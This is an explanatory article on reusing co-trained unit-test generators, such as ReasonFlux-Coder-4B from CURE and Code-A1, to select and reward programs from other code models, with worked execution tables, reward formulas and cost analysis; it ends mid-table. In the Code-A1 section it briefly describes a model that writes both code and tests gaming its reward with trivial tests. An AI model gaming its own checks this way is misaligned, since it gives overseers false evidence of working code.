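# Reusing a co-trained unit-test generator as a reward model for other code models

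## What it means to reuse a trained tester for another coder

Large language models can write programs from a description in plain English, but they often make mistakes. One way to catch the errors is to have a language model write tests too, run the programs on those tests, and trust the programs that pass. Since 2025, several research groups have trained a model that writes programs (the coder) together with a model that writes tests (the tester), which is called co-training. Each learns from the results of running the programs on the tests. The coder and the tester may be two models, or one model given two different prompts.

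After co-training ends, developers can use the tester on programs from a coder that had no part in its training, which is what "transfer" means here. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that transfer works both for picking good programs and for training a new coder. The direct evidence is still thin, consisting of a handful of experiments from 2025 and 2026.

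In these experiments, a unit test is an input paired with the output a correct program should give. Software engineers use the term more broadly. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, describes an executable test as a setup, an input or series of actions, and an "oracle" that decides whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable. Short programming puzzles need almost no setup, and the oracle only compares the program's output with the expected text.

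### A worked example

Suppose the task is to read a line of whole numbers and print the largest. A coder produces three programs. Program A is correct. Program B keeps a running maximum that starts at 0, so it goes wrong when every number is negative. Program C prints the last number on the line. The tester sees only the task, and writes four tests, of which the fourth is wrong (it ignores the minus signs and takes −8 to be larger than −3). Running every program on every test gives the execution table:

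| Test | Input | Expected output | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 1 2 | 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | 1 5 9 | 9 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | −4 −2 −7 | −2 | pass | fail | fail |
| 4 (wrong) | −3 −8 | −8 | fail | fail | pass |
| Tests passed | | | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Best-of-N selection samples N programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests. Here N is 3, and the procedure selects Program A, which is correct. It uses only the pass counts, so it cannot establish that Program A is correct or that test 4 is wrong.

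The four tests differ widely in usefulness. Test 2 is correct but doesn't help choose between the programs, because all three pass it. Only Program C fails test 1. Test 3 decides the result, since without it each program would have two passes and the choice would be a guess. Test 4 is harmful because its expected output is wrong, so the correct program fails it and Program C passes by printing the same wrong answer. If the tester had made this mistake twice, with the input "−2 −6" and an expected output of −6 in place of test 3, Program C would have won by three passes to two.

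So a tester can still choose well when a quarter of its tests are wrong, but choose badly when its tests are only slightly worse. Liang and colleagues make the general point that a reported gain in code selection does not establish that the tests are correct, or vice versa. Wang and colleagues combine both kinds of tester error into one quantity, the margin, which is the average lead per test that a correct program has over a wrong one.

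Reinforcement learning uses the same table differently. The coder writes a batch of programs, each program is scored, and an update to the coder's weights makes higher-scoring programs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. With pass counts of 3, 2 and 2, Program A is above the batch average and the other two are below it, so the update pushes the coder towards programs like A. The lower-scoring programs also matter here, because their scores help set the average.

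The rule for turning the table into scores matters. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives a common strict rule in which a program earns 1 if it produces the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. It notes that this reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and their expected outputs trustworthy. Under this rule, all three programs in the table above score 0, including the correct one, because of a single bad test, so the coder would learn nothing from the task. Counting passes is less sensitive to a tester's occasional errors.

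The tester and the machine that runs its tests together act as a reward model, the usual name for a system that scores another model's outputs, whether the scores are used for selection or training. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward" in nearly this sense. It calls the model that writes the programs the "policy" and the model that writes the tests the "reward".

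### Why a tester is portable

A trained tester can be reused with another coder mainly because its tests, such as the input "3 1 2" with the answer "3", do not refer to any particular program. Wang and colleagues use a black-box tester, whose prompt contains the task description and a request for one new example (an input, an output and an explanation) but no candidate program. They also converted every task to plain-text input and output. For instance, a function call with the arguments "a" and [1, 2, 3] becomes two lines of input, "a" and "1 2 3", with the answer on a line of output. Any program that reads and prints lines can take such a test, whichever model or person wrote the program.

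One set of tests also serves every candidate program for a task. Wang and colleagues typically use 16 programs and 16 tests per task. The tester writes its 16 tests once, and the remaining work is 256 short program runs. A reward model that reads code has to process each program separately, so scoring each of 16 programs 16 times independently would take 256 calls to a language model. Programs from another coder for the same task can be run on the existing tests.

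Another reason to hope that a tester could judge a coder other than its partner, perhaps even a better one, is that writing a test does not require solving the whole task. Anyone can see that 3 is the largest of 3, 1 and 2 without writing a program. Wang and colleagues prompt the tester to begin with an input it can reliably handle and to work out the answer step by step. But an input that is easy for the tester may also be easy for a faulty program, as Test 2 was.

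Some testers are less portable than this. Ma and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B without training a coder alongside it, and it is a white-box tester, meaning that it reads a candidate program along with the task. Its tests are still inputs and outputs that can run on any candidate, but their content may depend on the program in the prompt. Using such a tester with a new coder therefore changes both the programs it judges and the text it reads before writing a test.

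Even for a black-box tester, a portable format does not guarantee useful tests. Test 3 settled the example only because Programs B and C both mishandle lists of negative numbers. Another coder might typically write programs that crash when the line holds a single number. All four test inputs have at least two numbers, so its faulty program would pass and fail the same tests as Program A. If co-training teaches a tester to look for its partner's particular mistakes, it may keep looking for them when it tests coders that make different ones.

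### From CodeT to co-training

The practice took its present shape in *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, OpenAI's model code-cushman-001 solved 33.5% with a single program, but when it wrote a hundred programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.4% of them. The model often produced a correct program, but nobody could tell which one it was. So the researchers asked the same model for tests, up to 500 per problem. Their prompt left the function's body empty and started a line for the model to complete with an input and an expected output. The model had no special training to write tests.

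CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the highest-scoring group. The rationale is that correct programs agree, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. In one HumanEval problem, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests and 30 incorrect ones passed 226, so counting passed tests alone would have picked an incorrect program. With code-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8%. The gain was much smaller on CodeContests, a set of harder competition tasks, where the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

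In *B⁴*, a later study by a different group, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined when choosing the program that passes the most tests is reliable. Their example has four programs and five tests, two of which are wrong. Two correct programs pass three tests each and an incorrect one passes four, so counting picks the incorrect one, while CodeT's product picks the correct pair (2 × 3 against 1 × 4). Assuming that programs and tests are independent samples, they prove that counting becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, provided that wrong programs do not pass all of them, and that it fails more often as the number of wrong programs grows. The result applies to co-trained testers because Wang and colleagues select by the number of tests passed alone.

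Reuse across coders is older than co-training. In one CodeT experiment, code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for four less capable models. Compared with tests that those models wrote for themselves, its tests raised the accuracy of the selected program by 1.8 to 15.9 percentage points on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The two weakest models gained the most. The tester was an ordinary code model and the best programmer of the five, so the experiment supports using a strong model's tests for weaker coders, but it doesn't show what training the tester adds. CodeT remains a baseline in newer work, such as *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

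In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced CURE, a method that trains the tester as well as the coder, using one model for both roles. For each practice task, the model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and a machine runs each program on each test to fill in the execution table. The dataset supplies some ground-truth tests, which researchers treat as correct, and programs that pass them count as right. The model then receives rewards for good programs and for tests that separate the right programs from the wrong ones. CURE needs the ground-truth tests but no ground-truth solutions.

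*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, which trains two separate models against each other. The tester learns to expose faults in the coder's programs, and the coder learns to pass the tester's tests. UTRL requires a reference solution for every task but no ground-truth tests. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes co-training without reference solutions or ground-truth tests. These methods differ in how much ground-truth information the tester receives during training, so "without supervision" may mean different things in different papers.

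### The claim, and what can change

The claim examined here is that a co-trained tester can select the best of several programs from a coder it never trained with, and that its tests can supply the reward when such a coder is trained with reinforcement learning. *Code-A1* (2026), another study of co-training, lists much the same two uses as the main purposes of machine-written tests: providing a reward signal for training and checking programs when a model is in use.

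Wang and colleagues tried both uses with ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, the smallest of their co-trained models. They used it to choose among programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and report that accuracy rose. They also used its tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and describe the gains as comparable to those from ground-truth tests. The second use places greater demands on the tester because a bad reward changes the coder, which then writes different programs for the tester to judge, whereas a bad choice in selection affects only one answer.

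Four things can change between training and reuse. The first is the coder's identity, which changes when a different set of weights writes the programs, even if it is only a later version of the same model. The second is the coder's strength, best measured by the share of tasks it solves on the first try. The third is the model family, and a switch from Qwen in training to GPT in reuse, for example, may also change the typical mistakes. The fourth is the kind of task. Wang and colleagues evaluated on five collections of programming problems, all in the plain-text format, but a test for a web service may need credentials or a prepared database. Some tasks also allow several correct answers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a program sorts records that have equal keys, and a test that requires one particular order may reject a correct program.

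Experiments that reuse a tester with another coder usually change several things at once. The selection experiment with GPT models changed the coder's identity, family and strength together but kept the same kind of task. The training experiment stayed with Qwen models but used an older generation and, again, a coder of different strength. A good result in either experiment shows that the combined changes did no great harm, but not which of them would still be harmless if it were larger.

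Strength is the easiest of the four to misread, because model names advertise size. The "4B" and "14B" stand for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a 4B tester that supplies rewards to a 14B coder looks like a small model supervising a stronger one. The first-try coding accuracies that Wang and colleagues report show the reverse:

| Model | Role in the reuse experiments | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces |
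|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | tester | 74.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | coder (selection) | 65.4% | 68.1% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | coder (selection) | 46.3% | 44.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | coder (training) | 36.4% | 33.5% | 7.3% |

The tester was better at coding than every coder it judged, and the same holds on the two remaining benchmarks, MBPP and CodeContests. Co-training explains little of that lead, because ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was trained from Qwen3-4B, which already solved 72.5% of the LiveBench tasks before co-training. Qwen3-4B is a newer model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In both experiments, then, tests from a stronger coding model helped weaker ones, as code-davinci-002's tests had in 2022.

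## How a tester learns, and what it learns from one coder only

What a tester learns from co-training depends on which tests the training rewards. CURE bases each test's reward on the results of running it on programs that the same model has just written. The tester therefore learns about faulty code only from the mistakes of one coder.

### One training step in CURE

Wang and colleagues trained on 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests. The execution table for each problem has a row for each of the 16 programs and a column for each of the 16 generated tests and each ground-truth test. A program that fails any ground-truth test counts as wrong. Without the ground-truth tests, CURE could not label the programs or score the generated tests.

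The ground-truth columns also supply the coder's reward, which is the number of ground-truth tests that a program passes. The 16 generated tests don't affect this reward. So the tester learns directly from the coder's programs, while the coder benefits from the tester's training only through the weights that the two roles share.

### The reward for a test

The rule for scoring a generated test needs only the number of wrong programs in the batch and the number of those that pass the test. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. With 16 programs, of which 10 are wrong, this gives:

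| Correct programs (6) | Wrong programs (10) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| all pass | none pass | +10 |
| all pass | 4 pass | +6 |
| all pass | all pass | 0 |
| at least one fails | none pass | 0 |
| at least one fails | 4 pass | −4 |

The printed formula (Equation 4 in the paper) needs some care. Write I = 1 for a correct program and I = 0 for a wrong one, and B = 1 if the program passes the test in question. The formula is then

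reward = −Σ(1 − I)B + (Π I·B) × Σ(1 − I)

The first sum counts the wrong programs that pass, and the last counts all the wrong programs. The product in the middle should be 1 when every correct program passes and 0 otherwise. As printed, it runs over all 16 programs, so a single wrong program (I = 0) makes it zero, and no test can earn a positive reward. But according to the paper's explanation, a test earns a positive reward for each wrong program that fails it, provided all the correct ones pass, so the product must run over the correct programs only.

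CURE then normalises the rewards of the tests written for the same task, so training favours those that score above the average. An easy test that every program passes earns 0, so if the other tests average +3, training discourages the easy test even though its expected output is right.

A simpler rule would give a reward of 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass, but Wang and colleagues argue that it would encourage trivial tests. They compared the two rules by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps. Under the simple rule, the chance that a wrong program passed a correct test (false acceptance, p01) was 42.2%, and the chance that it passed an incorrect test (shared error, p00) was 14.7%. Under the full reward, these rates were 36.5% and 9.1%.

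The reward is only as accurate as the labels on the programs. If no program in the batch is correct, the table cannot distinguish a test that catches real bugs from a mistaken one. Incomplete ground-truth tests cause a different problem. In an example from *Code-A1*, the task is to find all the unique triplets in a list that add up to a target. A model's program passed all the ground-truth tests but returned the same triplet more than once for the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. CURE would label this program correct, so a generated test that exposed the bug would count as a test that a correct program fails, and could not earn a positive reward.

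ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, the tester in both reuse experiments, learned from a version of this reward modified to shorten its long chains of reasoning. Among a task's tests, each one with an above-average reward scores the median response length of the above-average tests minus its own response length. Every other test gets the same score as the above-average test with the longest response.

Suppose three above-average responses are 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Before a final rescaling, they score +1,000, 0 and −2,000, and every below-average test also scores −2,000. Under this rule, the number of wrong programs a test catches affects its score only by helping to put it above or below the average. The tester's responses shrank to 64.8% of their original length. The rule may also favour inputs whose answers take few steps to work out, and those inputs could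 be worse at catching subtle bugs, but this is a guess based on the formula.

### Where the margin comes from

Wang and colleagues derived the reward from a simple model of one correct program, one wrong program and one generated test. The test is correct with probability p_u, the test accuracy. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability p01 and an incorrect test with probability p00. The correct program can gain a point on the wrong one, lose a point or tie:

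| Test | Wrong program | Probability | Correct program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | fails | p_u(1 − p01) | +1 |
| correct | passes | p_u × p01 | 0 |
| incorrect | fails | (1 − p_u)(1 − p00) | 0 |
| incorrect | passes | (1 − p_u)p00 | −1 |

The average lead per test is the margin:

μ = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

The reward estimates this quantity for a single test. In the example with 10 wrong programs, the test that earned +6 has an estimated p_u of 1 and an estimated p01 of 0.4, so its margin is 0.6. The test that earned −4 has an estimated p_u of 0 and an estimated p00 of 0.4, so its margin is −0.4. Multiplying each margin by 10, the number of wrong programs, gives the two rewards.

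Wang and colleagues then prove that if the tests are independent and μ is above 0, the probability that the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests, m, grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the average lead per test settles near μ and the total lead is m times that average. If μ is 0, the probability approaches one half. If μ is negative, it approaches 0, so adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to score higher.

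The theorem also gives a minimum probability that the correct program finishes ahead, 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), where μ is the margin and m is the number of tests. With p01 and p00 from the comparison above (0.365 and 0.091) and an illustrative test accuracy of 0.7, the margin is 0.7 × 0.635 − 0.3 × 0.091, or about 0.42. (ReasonFlux-Coder-14B, which Wang and colleagues trained for 350 steps from the same base model, reached 73.3% test accuracy on LiveBench.) Over 16 tests, the correct program leads by 6.7 passes on average. The formula gives a minimum chance of only 29% that it finishes ahead, but a direct calculation from the probabilities in the table gives 99.8%. Because the bound is so loose, it is more useful for showing that the sign of μ matters than for choosing the number of tests.

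### What changes with another coder

Wang and colleagues don't work out what happens to the margin when a different coder writes the programs. The argument below is an inference from their definitions, with illustrative numbers.

Test accuracy depends on the tester and the task, not the coder. If a black-box tester writes that the largest of −3 and −8 is −8, the test is wrong whoever wrote the program. Accuracy can change with the tasks. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's, for example, was 86.8% on LiveCodeBench and 65.8% on CodeForces. False acceptance and shared error depend on whose wrong programs the tester is judging, so both can change with a new coder even if the tester stays the same.

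| Wrong programs | p_u | p01 | p00 | Margin μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as in CURE's comparison | 0.7 | 0.365 | 0.091 | 0.42 |
| subtler bugs | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.091 | 0.11 |
| very subtle bugs | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.091 | about 0 |
| same misreading as the tester | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.90 | −0.025 |

In the second and third rows, the new coder's bugs appear on fewer inputs, so its wrong programs pass more of the correct tests. One would expect this from a stronger coder, which presumably no longer makes obvious mistakes. With everything else fixed, μ turns negative once p01 exceeds about 0.96.

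But everything else probably would not stay fixed. If each input has one correct output, a program that passes an incorrect test must have given the same wrong answer as the tester. Suppose a bug shows on 2% of inputs, and the inputs on which the tester makes mistakes are otherwise ordinary. Then p00 can't be above 0.02, and the margin is at least 0.7 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.008. More generally, the margin is at least (2p_u − 1)(1 − p01). This is positive whenever more than half the tests are correct and the bug ever shows, so under those conditions subtle bugs alone can bring the margin close to zero but can't make it negative.

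A tiny positive margin doesn't help much with 16 tests, however. A bug that shows on 2% of inputs would escape all the correct tests about 80% of the time, and the faulty program would then at least tie with a correct one. The theorem guarantees that enough tests would separate the two programs, but that could take hundreds of tests.

The last row of the table is worse because the tester makes mistakes on the same inputs as the coder. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest number on a line and counts repeats, so that the answer for "5 5 3" is 5. The coder and the tester both ignore repeats and answer 3, though they are both right on lines without repeats. The faulty program passes every test, including the incorrect ones, while a correct program fails each test in which the largest number is repeated. The table shows a milder case, in which the tester still gets some of the difficult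 inputs right. Even so, the margin is slightly negative.

Chen and colleagues also note in *B⁴* that shared error can rise when a model misinterprets the problem. *CoSPlay* makes the related point that self-generated tests are often "spuriously coupled with wrong code", and responds with a method that improves programs and tests together while a model is in use.

Changing the coder doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. In CURE, the same weights write the programs and the tests, so a shared misreading should be especially likely. CURE's reward does discourage this, since an incorrect test loses a point for every wrong program that passes it. An unrelated coder might misread different tasks, in which case p00 would fall and the tester would work better than it did with the coder it was trained with. Or an ambiguous task description might mislead most models in the same way. The definitions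 alone don't determine which is more common.

### When the average margin misleads

The theorem assumes that the tests are independent. In CURE, this is reasonable for a single task and pair of programs, because the model writes each test in a separate response to the same prompt. But the margin varies with the task and the pair, and 0.42 is an average over many tasks and pairs.

Suppose the tester's tests are all correct on seven tasks in ten and all wrong on the other three, because it misreads them. Its average accuracy is still 0.7, and with the same p01 and p00 as before, its average margin is still 0.42. But on the three misread tasks the margin is −0.091, so more tests make the wrong choice more certain. As the number of tests grows, the share of tasks on which the correct program beats a given wrong one approaches 70%, not 100%.

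Averaging over programs also hides the wrong program with the highest score, which matters most because best-of-N selection has to put a correct program ahead of every wrong one. If nine of 10 wrong programs have crude bugs and pass 30% of the correct tests, while the tenth has a subtle bug and passes 95%, the average p01 is 0.365, the same as CURE's figure. The margin is about 0.46 against the crude programs, but 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.091, or about 0.008, against the subtle one. Even if the subtle program never passed an incorrect test, the margin would be only 0.035, and the program would tie with the correct one over 16 tests more than half the time.

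Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of spread is normal. They calculated false acceptance (p01) and shared error (p00) for each HumanEval problem with five code models. Shared error was close to zero for most problems, which is encouraging, but false acceptance was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. An average p01 of 0.4 is therefore a poor estimate of the value for any particular problem.

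Their results for CodeGen, an open code model, show how misleading the average can be. From its HumanEval data they took typical values of 0.3 for test accuracy, 0.4 for p01 and 0.1 for p00. These give a margin of 0.11, so out of 100 tests a correct program should pass about 11 more tests than a wrong one. But on problems for which CodeGen had written both correct and wrong programs, choosing the program that passed the most tests gave a correct one 28.6% of the time, compared with 32.5% for choosing at random. DeepSeek-Coder, a newer model, showed the same pattern (58.2% against 65.3%), although counting passes beat random choice for the other three models.

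These testers had no special training, and with 100 programs per problem, a wrong one had many chances to score highest. A co-trained tester choosing among 16 programs should do better, but a positive average margin doesn't guarantee good selection. Chen and colleagues also point out that wrong programs with similar structures and errors tend to pass and fail the same tests, which their own model does not account for. A new coder that repeats one mistake could fill a batch with copies of the same high-scoring wrong program.

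### What the partner teaches

The reward in CURE counts only the wrong programs in the current batch. In the earlier task of printing the largest number, if the partner coder's only common mistake is with negative numbers, a correct test with a single number earns 0, like any other test that every program passes. Training therefore makes the tester less likely to write that test, even though it would catch another coder's crash on single numbers.

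This should matter less if much of what the tester learns is how to work out the right answer, and the measurements suggest that it is. Wang and colleagues report that test accuracy rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points across the 7B and 14B models, while first-try coding accuracy rose by 5.3 points. The 14B model's test accuracy on LiveBench rose from 27.8% to 73.3%. With p01 and p00 held at CURE's values, that change would raise the margin from 0.11 to 0.44. Using the full reward instead of the simple one improves p01 and p00, but this would raise the margin much less, from about 0.36 to 0.42 at a test accuracy of 0.7.

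So most of the gain in this rough calculation comes from accuracy, which carries over to another coder on the same tasks. But a tester can also raise its accuracy by choosing easier inputs, which would also raise p01. The full reward discourages this only when the partner's wrong programs pass the easy tests.

The partner also writes different programs as its weights change during training, and sampling adds more variety, so the tester sees a range of mistakes across the 350 steps (50 for the 4B model). But these mistakes all come from successive versions of one model. Wang and colleagues present learning from the coder's typical failures as an advantage of the method, and it surely is for the partner. How much it helps another coder depends on how many of those failures the two coders share.

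### Code-A1 and a tester that reads the partner's code

*Code-A1* (March 2026) extends the idea of learning from a partner by having the tester read a candidate program before writing tests for it. *Code-A1* argues that this would be unsafe if one model played both roles, because the model could write trivial tests for its own code and collect an easy reward. It therefore uses separate models with opposed rewards, both starting from the same Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct checkpoint. Training used 9,688 hard Python problems, each with a reference solution.

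A training step begins with eight programs for each problem. For each program, the tester receives the task description and the code under the heading "Buggy Code", then writes eight sets of five tests. The system runs the inputs on the reference solution and discards tests that cause an error or repeat an earlier test. If the tester's expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test. Each program then runs on the tests written for it and on those in the Mistake Book, the paper's name for a store of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed.

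The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the new tests and the stored tests. Half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written, with the right expected output. The other half goes up when the program fails the new tests, and equals ½(pass rate on stored tests − pass rate on new tests + 1).

Suppose the tester writes five tests, one of which has a wrong answer that the system corrects. The program passes two of the five, and 70% of the stored tests. The tester earns ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.725. If the program also passes 40% of the tests in the coder's other new sets, the coder earns ½(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.55. If the program had passed all the new tests, the coder would have earned 0.85 and the tester only 0.575.

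The reference solution corrects the tests' answers, so if it is correct, every test the coder trains on is correct too. In terms of the margin, p_u is then 1 and shared error disappears. A tester used without a reference solution loses this correction. On UnLeakedTestBench, a set of tasks for evaluating test writers, only 36.8% of single tests from the 7B *Code-A1* tester were correct. Half the tester's reward in training depends on getting answers right. When the researchers removed this requirement from a 1.5B tester and let the reference solution supply every answer, its test accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model.

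A tester that reads its partner's code may become more specialized in spotting that coder's habits than one trained with CURE. In CURE, each test runs on all 16 programs, so it earns a high reward only if it catches a mistake that several of them make. In *Code-A1*, the reward for each set of tests comes from the one program that the tester has just read. The Mistake Book adds to the effect because it holds tests that this coder has failed and drops them as the coder learns to pass them.

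The triplet problem shows what such specialisation might look like. Before training, the tester's eight tests included an empty list and several ordinary mixed lists. After training, all eight lists contained repeated numbers, which is where the partner's program went wrong, and the empty list was gone. Another coder's program that crashed on an empty list would fail the old set and could pass the new one. This is a single example, selected to show how the tests improve. The tester could also see the partner's program in its prompt, and a different program might have led to different tests.

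The broader results are mixed. In an experiment with the 1.5B models, hiding the candidate program from the tester during training lowered the coder's HumanEval+ score from 72.7% to 68.7%. It also made the tester worse on UnLeakedTestBench, which measures whether tests are correct and how many planted bugs they catch. The partner coder did not write those bugs, so reading its code seems to have taught the tester something that applies beyond that partner's code.

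Another comparison does hint at specialisation, but the evidence is weak at best. The researchers also trained single models that served as both coder and tester and wrote tests from the task description alone. With five tests, these models caught slightly more of the planted bugs at all three sizes (55.6% against 53.1% for the 7B models), though fewer of their tests were correct. The differences are small, and the two methods differ in more than what the tester reads.

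After training, when the researchers use the tester to select among finished programs, they give it only the task description and run all the candidates on the same tests. The tester can no longer examine a program for weak points, so it has to rely on what it learned from reading its partner's code. In the paper's exchange of testers, the trained tester selected slightly better programs from the untrained coder than the untrained tester did, so what it learned was still of some use for another coder.

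## Choosing among another model's programs

When one model writes both the programs and the tests, a high best-of-16 score may be due more to good programs than to good tests. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues still used ReasonFlux-Coder-4B to write the tests but had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini write the programs.

For each task, a GPT model wrote 16 programs, and ReasonFlux-Coder-4B wrote 16 tests to choose among them. The selected program counted as right if it passed the ground-truth tests. For comparison, the GPT models also wrote 16 tests of their own to choose among the programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. "RF" stands for ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, and the means are simple averages of the five benchmarks.

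| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, one program | Best of 16, own tests | Best of 16, RF tests | GPT-4.1-mini, one program | Best of 16, own tests | Best of 16, RF tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 46.3 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| MBPP | 80.1 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 44.3 | 50.7 | 56.8 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| CodeContests | 38.8 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 58.1 |
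| CodeForces | 12.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 35.1 |
| Mean | 44.3 | 48.3 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

The transferred tester did better than the coder's own tests in all ten comparisons, by an average of 5.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. The gains over a single program are larger, at 9.5 and 7.0 points. But the models' own tests provide 4.0 and 5.2 of those points, so about three quarters of GPT-4.1-mini's improvement doesn't require the transferred tester.

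The gains for GPT-4.1-mini are also uneven, at 4.7 points on LiveBench and between 0.7 and 1.4 on each of the other four benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini gains at least 3.2 points on every benchmark, and its largest gain (7.7) is on CodeForces, where its own tests had helped very little.

The transferred tests may have worked better because more of them were correct, or because ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was less likely to misread a task the same way the GPT models did. The selection scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of programs from 2 to 16 and tests from 1 to 16. They report that ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was consistently a better tester than either GPT model or the untrained Qwen3-4B.

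### How much could be chance

Wang and colleagues measured the one-program accuracy of their own models over 16 runs, with standard errors of at most 0.4 points. They ran best-of-16 only once per benchmark because repeating it would take too much computing. They give no error estimates for the GPT results.

This matters most for GPT-4.1-mini. Its gain of 1.2 points on CodeContests is two or three of 200 problems, its 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench is about four of 511, and its 1.0 point on CodeForces is five of 500. If the two sets of tests were equally good but led to different outcomes on 20 of the CodeContests problems, the net difference would typically be four or five problems in one direction or the other, so a second run could easily reverse the result.

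The five results together are somewhat stronger evidence than any one of them. All five differences favour ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, which would happen about one time in 32 if the two sets of tests were equally good. So GPT-4.1-mini probably gained something, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The gain for GPT-4o-mini is much harder to attribute to chance. On CodeForces, the gain is about 38 problems. Even if the outcomes had differed on 100 problems, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 10.

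### The comparison with GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini with the transferred tester beats GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points over the five benchmarks (53.8% against 46.8%). But GPT-4o had only one attempt at each task, while GPT-4o-mini had 16 and a tester to choose among them.

With one program each, GPT-4o-mini scores 2.5 points below GPT-4o. Having GPT-4o-mini write 16 programs and choose one using its own tests adds 4.0 points, which puts it 1.5 ahead. Using tests from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B instead adds another 5.5 points, bringing the lead to 7.0, and only this last gain measures the transfer.

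The comparison shows that a cheaper model with many attempts can beat a single attempt by a more expensive one. The experiment had no best-of-16 result for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini would beat GPT-4o if both used this tester.

### What the API costs leave out

The same experiment reports the cost of calls to OpenAI's API, the paid service through which developers use the GPT models. Averaged over the five benchmarks and scaled to 1,000 tasks, the costs are:

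| Arrangement | API cost per 1,000 tasks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one program | $5.18 | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one program | $0.32 | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, best of 16, own tests | $10.54 | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, best of 16, RF tests | $5.04 | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, one program | $0.80 | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, best of 16, own tests | $36.16 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, best of 16, RF tests | $12.68 | 66.2% |

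Wang and colleagues conclude that the transferred tester improves on GPT-4o while reducing the cost. The reduction is only 14 cents per 1,000 tasks, and it seems to leave out the cost of running the tester. With either GPT model, choosing among 16 programs with RF tests costs almost exactly 16 times as much as generating one program, which is what generating the 16 programs alone should cost. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B runs on the user's own hardware, so using it adds nothing to the API bill.

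ReasonFlux-Coder-4B reasons at length before it gives each test. Its responses average 1,611 tokens on MBPP, 4,706 on CodeForces, and about 3,200 across all five benchmarks. Sixteen tests therefore take about 52,000 tokens per task. For the total cost to stay below GPT-4o's, the tester would have to cost less than about 0.3 cents per million tokens to run, which is implausibly cheap.

The saving is more plausible when the alternative is having a GPT model write its own tests. GPT-4o-mini's tests add $5.50 per 1,000 tasks, so the transferred tester is cheaper if it costs less than about 11 cents per million tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini, whose tests cost nearly twice as much as its programs, the break-even price is about 46 cents per million tokens.

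In the table, a single program from GPT-4.1-mini is more accurate on all five benchmarks than GPT-4o-mini with the transferred tester. It also costs less than a sixth as much, even before counting the cost of running the tester. A developer who can choose the coder would therefore gain more by switching to GPT-4.1-mini than by adding this tester to GPT-4o-mini.

### The tester was the better programmer

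ReasonFlux-Coder-4B was not only a better programmer than either GPT model on all five benchmarks, but also did better without them than with them. The next table compares its own programs with the better of the two transferred arrangements:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini, best of 16, RF tests | RF, one program | RF, best of 16, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 74.2% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
| MBPP | 89.6% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
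| LiveCodeBench | 74.1% | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| CodeContests | 58.1% | 54.6% | 59.9% |
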